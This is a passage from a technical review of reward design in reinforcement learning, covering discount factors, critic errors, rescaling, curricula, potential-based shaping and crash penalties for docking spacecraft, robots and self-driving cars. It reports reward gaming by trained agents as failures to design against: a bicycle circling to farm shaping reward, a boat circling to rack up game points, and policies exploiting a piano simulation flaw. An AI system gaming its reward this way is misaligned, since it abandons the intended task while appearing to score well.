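After 600,000 training episodes, the policy docked in all 1,000 test episodes, which began about 20 m from the target. To dock, it had to bring the ports within 0.15 m of each other on each axis, at a forward speed between 0.05 and 0.15 m/s. A policy trained with this method can therefore dock precisely, but it is unclear how much the second discount factor contributed, because Oestreich and colleagues did not train a policy with only one discount factor. Their reward also guided the craft towards the accelerations a conventional controller would have chosen.

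The landing work provides better evidence because the researchers compared the two arrangements. *Adaptive Guidance with Reinforcement Meta-Learning* (2019) repeats the finding that the terminal bonus hurt performance under a single discount factor, and adds that the two-discount method outperformed generalized advantage estimation (GAE).

Gaudet and colleagues had to give up GAE to use two discount factors because they had only one critic. Bootstrapping has to discount the future penalties and the future bonus at different rates, which isn't possible when the critic outputs only their sum. A separate critic for each part would solve this problem.

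Two discount factors can also make a policy put off the last part of a task. Suppose a final manoeuvre incurs a penalty of 500 and leads, ten steps later, to a bonus of 400. With the docking study's discount factors, the discounted penalty is 66 and the discounted bonus is 230 when the craft is 100 steps away from the manoeuvre, so the approach looks worthwhile. When the craft arrives, the values are 500 and 380, and waiting becomes the better choice. A single discount factor would favour the same choice from every distance. A bonus far larger than the remaining penalties makes such a reversal unlikely.

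### A rare bonus and the critic's errors

Even with a longer reach, a large bonus can be hard for the critic to learn. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the square of its errors, so a few large errors can outweigh many small ones. Suppose each ordinary step gives a reward of about 0.1 and docking gives a bonus of 100. If the critic predicts no bonus and the craft docks, the error at the last step is 100 and its square is 10,000. A million steps with an error of 0.1 each would contribute the same total.

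The docking also produces errors at the steps leading up to it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the squares of these errors add up to about 500,000 over a long approach. In a batch of 10,000 steps, an error of 1 at every step would add only 10,000. One successful episode can therefore account for 98% of the critic's total squared error. Because one network estimates the value of every state, fitting that episode also shifts the estimates for unrelated states.

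The policy's updates become noisier too. If 1% of attempts end in a docking and each docking earns a bonus of 100, the bonus averages 1 per attempt with a standard deviation of about 10. Averaging over roughly 10,000 attempts would reduce the noise to 0.1, the size of one ordinary reward. Until then, the policy has trouble learning from small penalties for fuel use or rough control. The noise is just as large when 99% of attempts succeed, because rare failures then have the same effect as rare successes.

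Many PPO programs divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation. This limits the size of the update, but a single very large advantage then makes the ordinary steps count for less. If 9,999 ordinary steps have advantages of size 0.1 and the docking step has one of size 100, the docking step raises the standard deviation from 0.1 to about 1. Each ordinary step then has a tenth of the influence it would have had without the docking.

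Rudin and colleagues saw this kind of instability in their four-legged robot, whose main reward arrives in the last second of the episode. A crash before then forfeits the reward, which made it hard to predict with the critic, and training could succeed or fail depending on the random seed. Besides removing the bootstrapping at the time limit, they shortened the episodes from 20 seconds to 6 and doubled the steps each robot took between updates from 24 to 48. With 4,096 simulated robots, that gave about 200,000 steps per update. In the shorter episodes, the robot could earn the main reward during a sixth of the training time rather than a twentieth.

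The robot also received a temporary guiding reward for moving toward the target at any speed. The training program removed this reward once the main reward reached half its maximum, so it could not affect the final behaviour. The paper does not establish which of these changes mattered most.

### What rescaling can and cannot fix

The simplest way to reduce large values is to multiply every reward by the same small number. Gaudet and colleagues multiply the rewards by $1-\gamma$ when they train the critic. A steady reward of $r$ adds up to $r/(1-\gamma)$, so this keeps the critic's output close to the size of a single reward. The scaling doesn't change which policy is best, but it also keeps the rewards in the same proportion, so a bonus a thousand times as large as an ordinary reward still dominates the squared error. If the training algorithm also rewards varied actions, as soft actor-critic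 does, the designer has to reduce that reward by the same factor to keep the two in balance.

Other programs divide rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the rewards or returns. The controller that chooses between the five stages in *From Orbit Matching to Docking* uses normalised rewards to steady the critic, because an unsuitable choice of stage can produce a reward of a very different size. But the scale changes as the policy improves. If the standard deviation rises from 0.5 before the first docking to 10 afterwards, a fuel penalty of 0.1 is normalised to 0.01 instead of 0.2, and the critic has to relearn all its estimates at a twentieth of their former size.

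Subtracting the average reward from each step is riskier, because it can change whether ending the episode early is best. Clipping extreme rewards can erase differences the designer intended. If the standard deviation is 1 and the program clips at 10, bonuses of 100 and 1,000 have the same effect.

PopArt, an adaptive rescaling method, avoids the relearning problem. It trains the critic to predict $(G-\mu)/\sigma$, where $G$ is the return and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are running estimates of its mean and standard deviation. Whenever these estimates change, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. For example, an output of 0.5 represents a return of 1 when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=2$. If $\mu$ becomes 1 and $\sigma$ becomes 10, the same output would represent a return of 6, so PopArt changes the output to 0, which represents 1. The critic keeps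 what it has learned, but the rare bonus still increases $\sigma$, so small differences between ordinary states still make up a tiny part of the error.

#### One scale for two stages of a task

Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem with safety limits. They trained a simulated two-armed spacecraft to approach a piece of tumbling debris, grip it and stop its rotation. When the craft breaks a limit, their method may end the episode, with a probability that depends on the size of the violation relative to the largest violations anywhere in the task.

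During capture, the body of the spacecraft should move no faster than 0.01 m/s. The approach requires about 0.1 m/s, so every episode exceeds this limit by 0.09 m/s, and that excess sets the scale for the termination probability. A drift that exceeds the limit by 0.01 m/s during capture could ruin the grip, but on that scale its termination probability is only 0.03 per step. The team replaced the single limit with a loose one of 0.08 m/s that always applies and a tight one of 0.01 m/s that applies only during contact, each with its own scale. This raised the termination probability for the same drift to about 0.5, partly because the team also doubled the maximum probability for the tight limit. In their ablation, the single-limit version failed as they had predicted.

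#### One critic for each kind of reward

Several teams working on legged robots separate the rewards instead of looking for one scale that suits them all. *RobotKeyframing* (2024) trains one critic for each group of rewards, normalises the advantages from each group and adds them with fixed weights. *BeamDojo* (2025) does the same for a humanoid that has to place its feet on small footholds, with one critic for the sparse foothold reward and another for the frequent rewards that shape its walk. With two groups, the combined advantage is

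$$A=w_1\frac{A_1-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}+w_2\frac{A_2-\mu_2}{\sigma_2}$$

The frequent rewards no longer become negligible when a rare bonus arrives. But normalisation also removes the effect of the bonus's size, because multiplying the bonus by 10 multiplies both $A_2$ and $\sigma_2$ by 10. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ now set the balance between the frequent rewards and the bonus, so a designer can no longer predict the policy's preferences by adding up the rewards for each ending. Before the first success, the advantages for the bonus consist almost entirely of the critic's errors, and normalisation scales those errors up to the size a real signal would have.

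Paired critics are still used, for example in *TactileStep* (2026), which trains a humanoid to control how its feet meet the ground, but it is less clear that they outperform a single critic. *Critic Architecture Matters* (Yardımcı, 2026) compared the two designs on a humanoid that had to walk and reach for objects. It trained each design only once, and the runs also differed in their update rule, curriculum and reward weights. As Yardımcı acknowledges, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the critic.

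### Crashes before the first success

None of these methods helps with a bonus that the policy has never received. An untrained craft that reaches the docking boundary usually arrives too fast, so it crashes many times before its first docking. Suppose 1% of its arrivals succeed. The chance that the first 100 all fail is 37%, and during such a run of failures the critic learns only that states near the target lead to a penalty. The policy then starts to avoid the target, which makes a first docking even less likely. A larger bonus has no effect until the craft has docked once. Even then, arrivals with a 1% success rate break even only if the bonus is 99 times the crash penalty.

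Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, deliberately created a similar situation for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. They greatly increased the collision penalty and trained sets of policies with Domino, an existing method for finding several different ways to do a task. Under the resulting policies, the arm never touched the button, and returns were close to zero.

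Their own method first searches over complete, smooth arm movements and keeps the most successful ones. It then trains the policies on batches that take half their data from those movements. Under the same heavy penalty, all these policies pressed the button and had much higher returns than the first group. Pressing the button was therefore still better than avoiding it under that reward, and the first group had settled in a local optimum.

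Penalties can also stop a policy from exploring. Random thrusting increases the control penalty, so a policy can raise its return by making its actions less random. Oestreich and colleagues warn that a heavy control penalty can reduce this randomness before the policy has learned to dock.

An early penalty can help. *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025) compared training with and without a penalty for touching the piano with any part of a robot hand except the fingertips. The policies trained with the penalty improved faster at first. After about 2 million episodes, both groups had the same score for playing the right notes, and both played with their fingertips. The policies without the penalty spent longer exploiting a flaw in the simulation that let them push their fingertips inside the piano. The penalty worked because it discouraged a bad technique without discouraging the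 hand from playing. A crash penalty can discourage a docking craft from docking at all, because the craft must enter the region where crashes happen.

### Starting near the goal

Training can begin with easy episodes and gradually move to harder ones, which is called a *curriculum*. In the 2022 docking task, a craft that starts 21 m from the chief and drifts inward at 0.1 m/s docks after about 10 steps without doing anything. Some random policies would also succeed from there, and the bonus would count at 89% of its value instead of 0.33%. Once the critic has learned that these states are valuable, a craft starting slightly further out can learn to reach them.

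Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues use such a curriculum for capturing debris. Training begins with the spacecraft already in position, about 0.45 m from a target that isn't rotating. Over the first 70% of training, the maximum starting distance increases steadily by 0.5 m and the target's maximum rotation rises to 0.25 radians per second about each axis. The minimum starting distance stays the same, so the policy keeps practising capture, which it might otherwise forget while learning to approach.

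The finished policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials after about 50 minutes of training on one desktop computer. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues list ablations of other parts of the method but not of the curriculum, so how much the curriculum contributed to this success is unknown.

*From Orbit Matching to Docking* uses a three-level curriculum for its first stage, matching the target's orbit. The maximum differences in orbital tilt and in the orientation of the orbital plane around the Earth's axis both grow from 5° to 20° and then 45°. The velocity change available at each step rises from 400 to 600 and then 1,200 m/s, while the reward stays the same. The first two levels took about 0.9 million training steps together, and the last took 2.2 million. The resulting controller succeeded in 97% of 1,000 test episodes. Using a separate controller for docking serves a similar purpose,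 because that controller always starts within 12 m of the target and never has to find it from far away.

Another option is to relax the definition of success. *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous* (2026) describes a docking policy trained from 50 m away with a temporarily looser limit on arrival speed. The policy improved at reaching the target but often came close without meeting the position tolerance. It received only its position, not its velocity, so it had little basis for deciding when to brake. According to the paper, adding a limit on final speed would require new tuning. A policy that has learned to arrive fast may have to relearn much of its approach when the limit tightens.

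### Increasing the penalty as the policy improves

A designer can also keep the starting positions and introduce the consequences of a crash gradually, much as Knox and colleagues suggest for driving. The break-even formula for waiting suggests how fast the penalty can grow. With no step cost or timeout penalty, an attempt is better than waiting as long as

$$C<\frac{p}{1-p}\,B$$

where $p$ is the current chance of success. For a bonus of 1, the crash penalty has to stay below 0.11 when 10% of attempts succeed, but it can rise to almost 9 when 90% do. The relevant success rate is the one during training, when the policy still varies its actions at random. Tests usually switch this variation off, so a schedule based on test results could raise the penalty too soon.

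*SEA-Nav* (2026) trains four-legged robots to navigate among obstacles and varies the chance that a collision ends the episode. Early in training the chance is low, so the robot can usually continue towards its goal after hitting something. The chance rises and falls with a counter, which goes up when an episode ends close enough to the goal and down when it ends too far away. The robot also receives a penalty when a collision ends the episode, so that it cannot benefit from colliding repeatedly.

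After such a collision, training resumes from a state shortly before it, so the robot can practise the difficult moment without repeating the whole route. Hao removed termination altogether in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, whereas *SEA-Nav* reintroduces termination as the robot gets better at reaching its goal.

A schedule that can lower the penalty as well as raise it protects against raising it too quickly. If the robot starts to avoid difficult routes and reaches fewer goals, the schedule makes collisions less likely to end the episode, so the robot has another chance to learn. *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices* (2025) adjusts a fuel penalty up and down in the same way. Every adjustment also changes the returns that the critic predicts, so small steps are safer than a sudden switch to the full penalty.

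## Rewards for getting closer, and what goes wrong when the episode ends

An agent can learn to collect a shaping reward instead of doing the task the reward was meant to help it learn, as two failures from the 1990s show. Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their report that the bicycle circled near its starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 m. It collected the reward on one half of each lap and lost nothing on the other half. In the other failure, also recounted in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

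In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced such failures to one fault that let the robot earn the extra reward, undo its progress without penalty and earn the reward again.

### Rewarding the change in a potential

Their remedy starts with a *potential*, a number $\Phi(s)$ that the designer assigns to every state, higher for states that seem closer to success. The shaping term for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

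$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

A robot that moves to a better state receives the increase in potential as reward, and it loses the same amount if it goes back, apart from the small effect of $\gamma$.

Klassen illustrates this with a row of four positions leading to a goal, without discounting. Every move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going back and forth gains 1 each time and can go on for ever. If the designer instead gives the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still gives 2 but a step back gives −4. The two steps together give −2, as they did before shaping.

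The same cancellation works over a whole episode. Discounting each step's shaping term and adding them up over $N$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice with the same power of $\gamma$, once with a plus sign as the end of a step and once with a minus sign as the start of the next, so the two copies cancel and the sum telescopes. If the task never ends, $\gamma^N$ approaches zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. No action can change the starting state, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the best, and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

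Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of shaping term can change the best policy in some task. Such a term may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to know enough about how that task works to check.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will be faster or reach the best policy. A policy can stay stuck in a local optimum even with a potential-based shaping term.

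The critic's error shows how the term affects training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, point out that a critic trained on the shaped reward should learn $V-\Phi$ instead of the ordinary value $V$. Once it has, the error is

$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\left[V(s')-\Phi(s')\right]-\left[V(s)-\Phi(s)\right]=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

and the potential has dropped out. Shaping therefore guides the policy only while the critic has yet to learn it. A critic that starts at zero on the shaped reward produces the same errors as one that starts at $\Phi$ on the original reward. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved the corresponding result for learners that estimate the value of each action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that the equivalence holds in the tabular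 case, where the learner stores a separate value for every state. With a neural network it is approximate, and rescaling the rewards during training disturbs it further.

Choosing a potential therefore amounts to choosing the critic's initial value estimates. The ideal estimate is the value of each state under the best policy. In a test on a grid world where moves sometimes went in a random direction, Ng and colleagues approximated this value from the distance to the goal and the chance that a move succeeds. In a harder version, where the policy had to collect flags in order, a potential based on estimated values sped up learning.

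Distance alone is a poor estimate of how well a docking attempt is going. A craft approaching the chief at 4 m/s from 25 m away needs 96 m to stop, so it is bound to crash, yet a distance-based potential gives it the same value as a craft drifting in at 0.1 m/s from the same distance. Adding speed to the potential could give the two craft different values without changing the best policy.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the choice matters. They trained PPO policies on a 9-by-9 grid with a line of lava across it and a single gap. Stepping into the lava ended the episode, and the policy saw only a small area in front of it. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the shortest path through the gap. The table gives the average success rate over the whole of training, for ten runs per entry:

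| Reward | 7-by-7 view | 5-by-5 view |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward alone | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| With straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| With shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Both potentials have the same guarantee, but only the shortest-path version helped. The unshaped policies failed mainly because they couldn't find the gap. The shortest-path potential indicates where the gap is, which straight-line distance does not, but computing it requires a map that the policy never receives.

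### The potential of the final state

When a robot's episode ends, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ does not vanish, and the policy can influence it because it depends on where the robot finishes. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first earns a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. From a starting state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are $100+10\gamma$ for the first and $1000\gamma$ for the second, so the second has the higher shaped reward at any discount factor above about 0.1.

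Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step. That fails because the total shaping reward still depends on the potential of the state just before the end. The solution is to set the potential of the final state to zero and still apply the formula. The last step then subtracts the potential the robot has built up, so the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ however the episode ends.

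In the docking task of Hamilton and colleagues, the shaping term of 0.0125 per metre corresponds to a potential of $-0.0125d$, where $d$ is the distance. This is −1.56 at 125 m and −0.25 at the docking boundary. The time limit counts as a real ending here because it has its own penalty. Without discounting, the correction changes the totals as follows.

| Ending, from 125 m | Terminal reward | Shaping as published | Total | Shaping with zero final potential | Total |
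|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | +1 | 1.31 | 2.31 | 1.56 | 2.56 |
| Crash at 20 m | −1 | 1.31 | 0.31 | 1.56 | 0.56 |
| Sit still until time runs out | −1 | 0 | −1.00 | 1.56 | 0.56 |
| Leave the area | −1 | −0.94 | −1.94 | 1.56 | 0.56 |

Under the published reward, a craft that crashes keeps its 1.31 of shaping reward. With the correction, the shaping reward is 1.56 however the episode ends, so only the terminal rewards differ. The three failures score the same because their penalties are equal. The designer can now make a crash worse than waiting by setting the crash penalty above the timeout penalty, rather than above 2.31.

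The published term also lacks the $\gamma$ in the formula, and Grześ shows that the guarantee does not hold for the plain difference $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ when later rewards are discounted. Compared with the exact form, the plain difference adds a penalty of $(1-\gamma)\times0.0125$ per metre of distance at every step. At the study's discount factor, the penalty is about 0.018 per step for a craft 125 m away, which encourages it to hurry. With both corrections, the discounted returns are 1.57 for the 500-step docking, 1.56 for waiting and 1.00 for the full-thrust crash, whereas the published reward ranked that crash above the slow docking.

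Grześ shows that without discounting, the final states can have any potential, as long as it is the same for all of them. With discounting, a positive potential would act as a bonus for every ending, including crashes, and discounting would reduce that bonus less when the episode ended earlier. Setting the potential of all final states to zero avoids this problem.

### A windfall on the last step

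The zero-potential rule makes the totals correct by putting a large correction on the last step. If the potential is negative everywhere else, the robot receives a positive shaping reward for entering any final state, however bad.

In the corrected docking task, a craft just inside the 200 m limit has a potential of −2.5. If it drifts out, the shaping term adds 2.5 on that step and the failure penalty subtracts 1, for a net +1.5. Docking from just outside the docking boundary gives 0.25 plus the bonus of 1, or 1.25. While the critic still estimates zero everywhere, leaving therefore appears better than docking. Over the whole episode the craft gains nothing by leaving, because it lost shaping reward on the way out, but those losses came many steps earlier.

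Shaping with a potential is equivalent to using that potential as the critic's initial value estimate. Near the edge this estimate is −2.5, so leaving, with a penalty of 1, seems better than staying. This incentive to leave disappears once the critic has learned the true values there.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that this windfall would increase early deaths in lava. Halfway to the goal, under the straight-line potential, a step into lava earns about 0.5 in shaping reward, and the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The table gives the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps:

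| Reward | 7-by-7 view | 5-by-5 view |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward alone | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| With straight-line potential | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| With shortest-path potential | 28.9% | 43.0% |

The increase fits the prediction, but the windfall may not be the only cause. The straight-line potential also pulls the policy towards the lava whenever the gap is elsewhere. Repeating the lava runs with a constant added to the potential would help separate the two explanations, because a constant changes the windfall but not the direction of the pull. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried such a constant only on a grid with walls instead of lava.

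They also tested lowering the potential of the squares next to the lava, an intuitive safety measure. It made no detectable difference to learning, and 56.3% of early episodes still ended in lava. The lower potential discourages a policy from approaching the lava, but it also raises the reward for stepping in from one of those squares by exactly the amount of the reduction. Potential-based shaping cannot discourage an ending, so a designer who wants to do that has to use the terminal reward.

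### When the time limit is only a cut-off

Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set it to zero at the goal and in lava but keep the ordinary potential at the time limit. The right choice at the time limit depends on whether the critic bootstraps there.

If the time limit is a real ending, the potential must be zero. If it is an artificial cut-off, the algorithm bootstraps from the critic's estimate. On the shaped reward that estimate is $V(s_N)-\Phi(s_N)$, so it already subtracts the final potential. Keeping the potential in the last shaping term makes the two cancel:

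$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_N)+\gamma\left[V(s_N)-\Phi(s_N)\right]=\gamma V(s_N)$$

Setting the potential to zero and also bootstrapping corrects for the same thing twice. Suppose the docking task had an artificial time limit with no penalty, and a craft was hovering at 125 m when time ran out. With a critic that had learned the correct values, the error would be zero if the program kept the potential. Setting the potential to zero would make the error +1.54, more than the docking bonus, so the update would reinforce hovering.

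### Change in distance, nearness and approach only

Many published rewards use distance without following the potential formula exactly. Three forms are common, and a designer can compare them by asking what a robot earns for standing still and for moving 1 m closer and then 1 m back:

| Reward, with weight $k$ | Standing still | One metre in and out |
|---|---|---|
| Change in distance, $k(d_{t-1}-d_t)$ | 0 | 0 |
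| Nearness, $k$ per step within range | $k$ per step | $k$ per step |
| Approach only, $k\max(0,\,d_{t-1}-d_t)$ | 0 | $k$ |

The 2022 docking task bases this reward on the *change in distance*. Without discounting, the robot earns a net reward from its movements only if it ends up closer than it started.

A reward for being near the dock, unlike a reward for getting closer to it, can make hovering more rewarding than docking. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a walking humanoid, makes the same distinction between direct shaping, which rewards the current value of a measure such as tracking accuracy, and potential-based shaping, which rewards an improvement in it.

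*Approach only*, the reward used for the bicycle, gives the robot $k$ per unit of distance it approaches and no penalty for retreating. Around any closed loop the robot approaches as far as it retreats, so on every lap it earns $k$ times half the total change in distance, counting both approach and retreat as positive.

If the docking task did not penalize retreating, a craft could swing between 125 m and 25 m from the chief at full thrust, completing seven inward runs within the time limit. Provided that it stayed within the limit on control use, it would receive a total reward of 8.75, or 7.75 after the timeout penalty, compared with 2.31 for docking. With the study's discount factor, the swings would return about 1.07. The fastest docking would return more, at 1.33, but docking within the distance-dependent speed limit would return only 0.45.

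Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained 20 policies with an approach-only reward, ten on the lava grid and ten on the grid with walls, and none of them learned the task. When the policies chose their most likely action at each step, they looped in nearly every episode. In episodes that ran out of time, the shaping rewards totalled 11.0 to 11.5 on average, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 under potential-based shaping that used the same distance.

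Similar behaviour can appear without a distance term. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy trained on the score of a boat-racing game, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

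#### When approach-only rewards are safe

An approach-only reward is safe from this kind of farming if going back and forth costs more than it earns. If the robot can change its distance by at most $v$ per step and each step costs $c$, a loop of two steps earns at most $kv$ and costs $2c$. Longer loops do no better, because at least half of their movement has to be retreat. Farming is therefore unprofitable when

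$$kv<2c$$

The robot-arm reward in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* passes this test. One term, with a weight of 1.0, rewards only movement toward the goal. Each step covers at most 0.05 m and carries a penalty of 0.05, so one step back and one step forward earn at most 0.05 and lose 0.10. The arm also loses its distance from the goal in metres at every step. Because the goal counts as reached within 0.03 m, the two steps lose at least another 0.06. With the step penalty alone, the weight could rise to 2 before the arm could move back and forth without losing reward.

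Hao chose the approach term so that the arm could move away from the goal to get around an obstacle without an extra penalty. A potential-based term would also allow this, because it returns the reward lost on the detour when the arm moves back toward the goal. The approach term made little difference in this task. Policies trained with it reached the goal safely in 94.3% of tests at the training obstacle size and 89.4% at the largest size, compared with 93.7% and 88.3% for policies trained without it.

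A step cost has to be large enough for the robot's speed. In the docking task, it would have to exceed 0.009 per step to cancel the gain from the 100 m swings, and a cost that large increases the incentive to fail early.

A designer can also use an unsafe shaping term early in training and reduce its weight to zero before the end. Forbes and colleagues describe a published method that does this gradually. It preserves the original best policy because no shaping remains at the end, but it gives less guidance late in training. A policy that has spent most of its training going in circles may also have stopped exploring, so it may not recover even after the weight reaches zero.

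### Adding a constant to the potential

Adding a constant to every potential except those of final states leaves the best policy unchanged, but it changes the reward on each step and so the value an untrained critic assigns to each action. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) worked out which constant helps most. They used *Q-values*, estimates of the return from taking a particular action in a particular state.

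After the first try of an action, its Q-value rises if the shaped reward is greater than $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$, where $Q_{\text{init}}$ is the initial estimate, and falls if it is smaller. Ideally, steps that raise the potential should be above this threshold and all others below it. To arrange this, Müller and Kudenko define

$$\Phi_b(s)=\Phi(s)+\frac{b}{\gamma-1}$$

which adds $b$ to the reward of every step except the last. If the ordinary reward per step is $r$, the best choice is $b=(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}-r$.

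Initial Q-values matter even with an ideal potential. In a 25-by-25 grid, Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal values as the potential and varied only the initial Q-values. With initial values of 1 or −1, the policy hadn't learned a good route after 100,000 steps. With zero, it improved quickly but took longer to stabilize, and 0.01 removed that delay. At zero, untried actions had the same estimate as actions already found to be best, so the learner could not distinguish them.

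Their main tests covered three standard tasks:

- **Grid world.** The potential was based on the distance to the goal, and the discount factor was 0.95. When the goal gave the only reward, the policy learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if $b$ matched the initial Q-values. When every step cost 1 instead, the matching $b$ gave mixed results: some runs learned very quickly and others not at all.
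- **Cart Pole.** The policy moves a cart to balance a pole and earns 1 per step. Values of $b$ at or below zero led to faster learning and better policies than no shaping. Positive values led to scores near zero.
- **Mountain Car.** A weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and every step costs 1. The policy learned the task reliably only with $b$ at 0 or 1, and 1 was better.

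The last step explains much of this pattern. With a discount factor of 0.95 and $b=1$, the constant is −20, so the shaping reward for any ending rises by 20. Müller and Kudenko also zeroed the potential at the time limit, and in some grid-world runs the agent kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time. In Cart Pole, where the discount factor is 0.99, $b=1$ would add 100 to the reward for dropping the pole. The extra reward does less harm in Mountain Car because, apart from the time limit, episodes end only at the goal.

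Khabibullaev and Dandekar added a constant to the potential to address a different problem. On their grid with walls and the smaller view, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned and looped until time ran out. The potential was negative, so the policy earned a small reward on every step, even when it stood still. Before discounting, the failed runs earned more from an episode that timed out than from one that reached the goal. Adding 1 to the potential turned that small reward into a small penalty, but 2 of 10 runs still failed, whereas none failed without shaping. The cause of the loops remains unknown.

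Müller and Kudenko also show that a constant cannot make up for a potential with too wide a range. If reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns nothing, the potentials have to lie within a range of 1. Otherwise the last step makes either success look bad or some failure look good to an untrained learner. In the docking task, where success earns 1 and failure costs 1, the same reasoning allows a range of 2. The published 0.0125 per metre gives a range of 2.25 between 20 m and 200 m, so no constant can fix both ends. A weight of 0.01 per metre gives a range of 1.8, which fits. The table shows the calculated reward for the last step, shaping included:

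| Last step | $\Phi=-0.0125d$ | $\Phi=2.5-0.0125d$ | $\Phi=1.1-0.01d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | +1.25 | −1.25 | +0.10 |
| Crash | −0.75 | −3.25 | −1.90 |
| Leave the area | +1.50 | −1.00 | −0.10 |

Only the last potential gives docking a positive reward and both failures a negative one. Its drawback appears closer to the target, where the potential is high and discounting by $\gamma$ subtracts a small fraction of it from the reward at every step. At 30 m, with the study's discount factor, the craft would have to approach at more than 0.92 m/s to receive a positive shaping reward, which is far too fast to dock safely. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 lowers the required speed to 0.08 m/s.

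## How large a crash penalty should be, and what it cannot buy

A crash penalty sets an exchange rate between crashes and everything else in the reward. If a short cut saves an amount $s$ in time and fuel charges but adds $q$ to the chance of crashing instead of docking, a policy gains by taking it whenever

$$s>q\,(B+C)$$

In the 2024 docking reward, the bonus and the crash penalty are both 1, and each one-second step subtracts 0.01. Without discounting, saving one second therefore offsets an extra half a percentage point of crash risk. No real mission would accept that trade. For one extra crash in 10,000 dockings to outweigh saving one second per docking, the sum of the bonus and the penalty, $B+C$, would have to exceed 100.

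This exchange rate applies only to crashes. A craft that docks at 0.19 m/s, just under the limit of 0.2 m/s, earns the same bonus as one that docks at 0.05 m/s. A larger crash penalty changes how much risk the policy takes, but it still doesn't penalize near misses.

### The crash rates that driving rewards accept

Research on self-driving cars provides the best evidence of how designers set this exchange rate. Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. For nine of the ten, they had to ask the authors for missing details of the task. One of the ten tasks made collisions impossible, which left nine reward functions to analyse.

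The break-even probability $p$ between driving and staying parked, introduced earlier, converts to a distance per collision:

$$\text{distance per collision}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac12\right)L$$

Here $L$ is the length of a trip, $p/(1-p)$ is the number of successful trips per crash at break-even, and the half accounts for the distance covered on the trip that crashes.

One of the nine rewards trains a car to cross road junctions. It gives 1 for crossing, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. A successful crossing returns 0.8, waiting until the 20-second limit returns −1, and a crash halfway returns −10.1. Driving and waiting score the same on average when the car makes about five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 m long, so a car that collides every 0.11 km scores as well as one that waits.

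LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, has the strictest of the nine reward functions. Its collision penalty rises with the square of the car's speed, and driving breaks even at one collision every 1.02 km. (The journal article prints the return of the crash as −515.71, but its own formula gives about −2,342, the value that leads to the published result.) Knox and colleagues estimate that even under this reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still break even.

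That comparison implies that the drunk teenager drives about 2,000 km per collision. The junction reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 to be as strict, with a successful crossing still worth 1. Knox and colleagues assume that drinking multiplies a driver's risk by 37, so the penalty would have to be nearly 7 million to match a sober teenager. A critic would have great difficulty learning from rewards on such different scales.

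Under the other seven rewards, the crash scores higher than staying parked, so they have no break-even point. One reward for driving round a roundabout subtracts 10 for a collision but can add 5 for every tenth of a second at the best speed, so the penalty equals the reward for 0.2 seconds at that speed. Another reward subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle and 1,000 for each second in the opposite lane.

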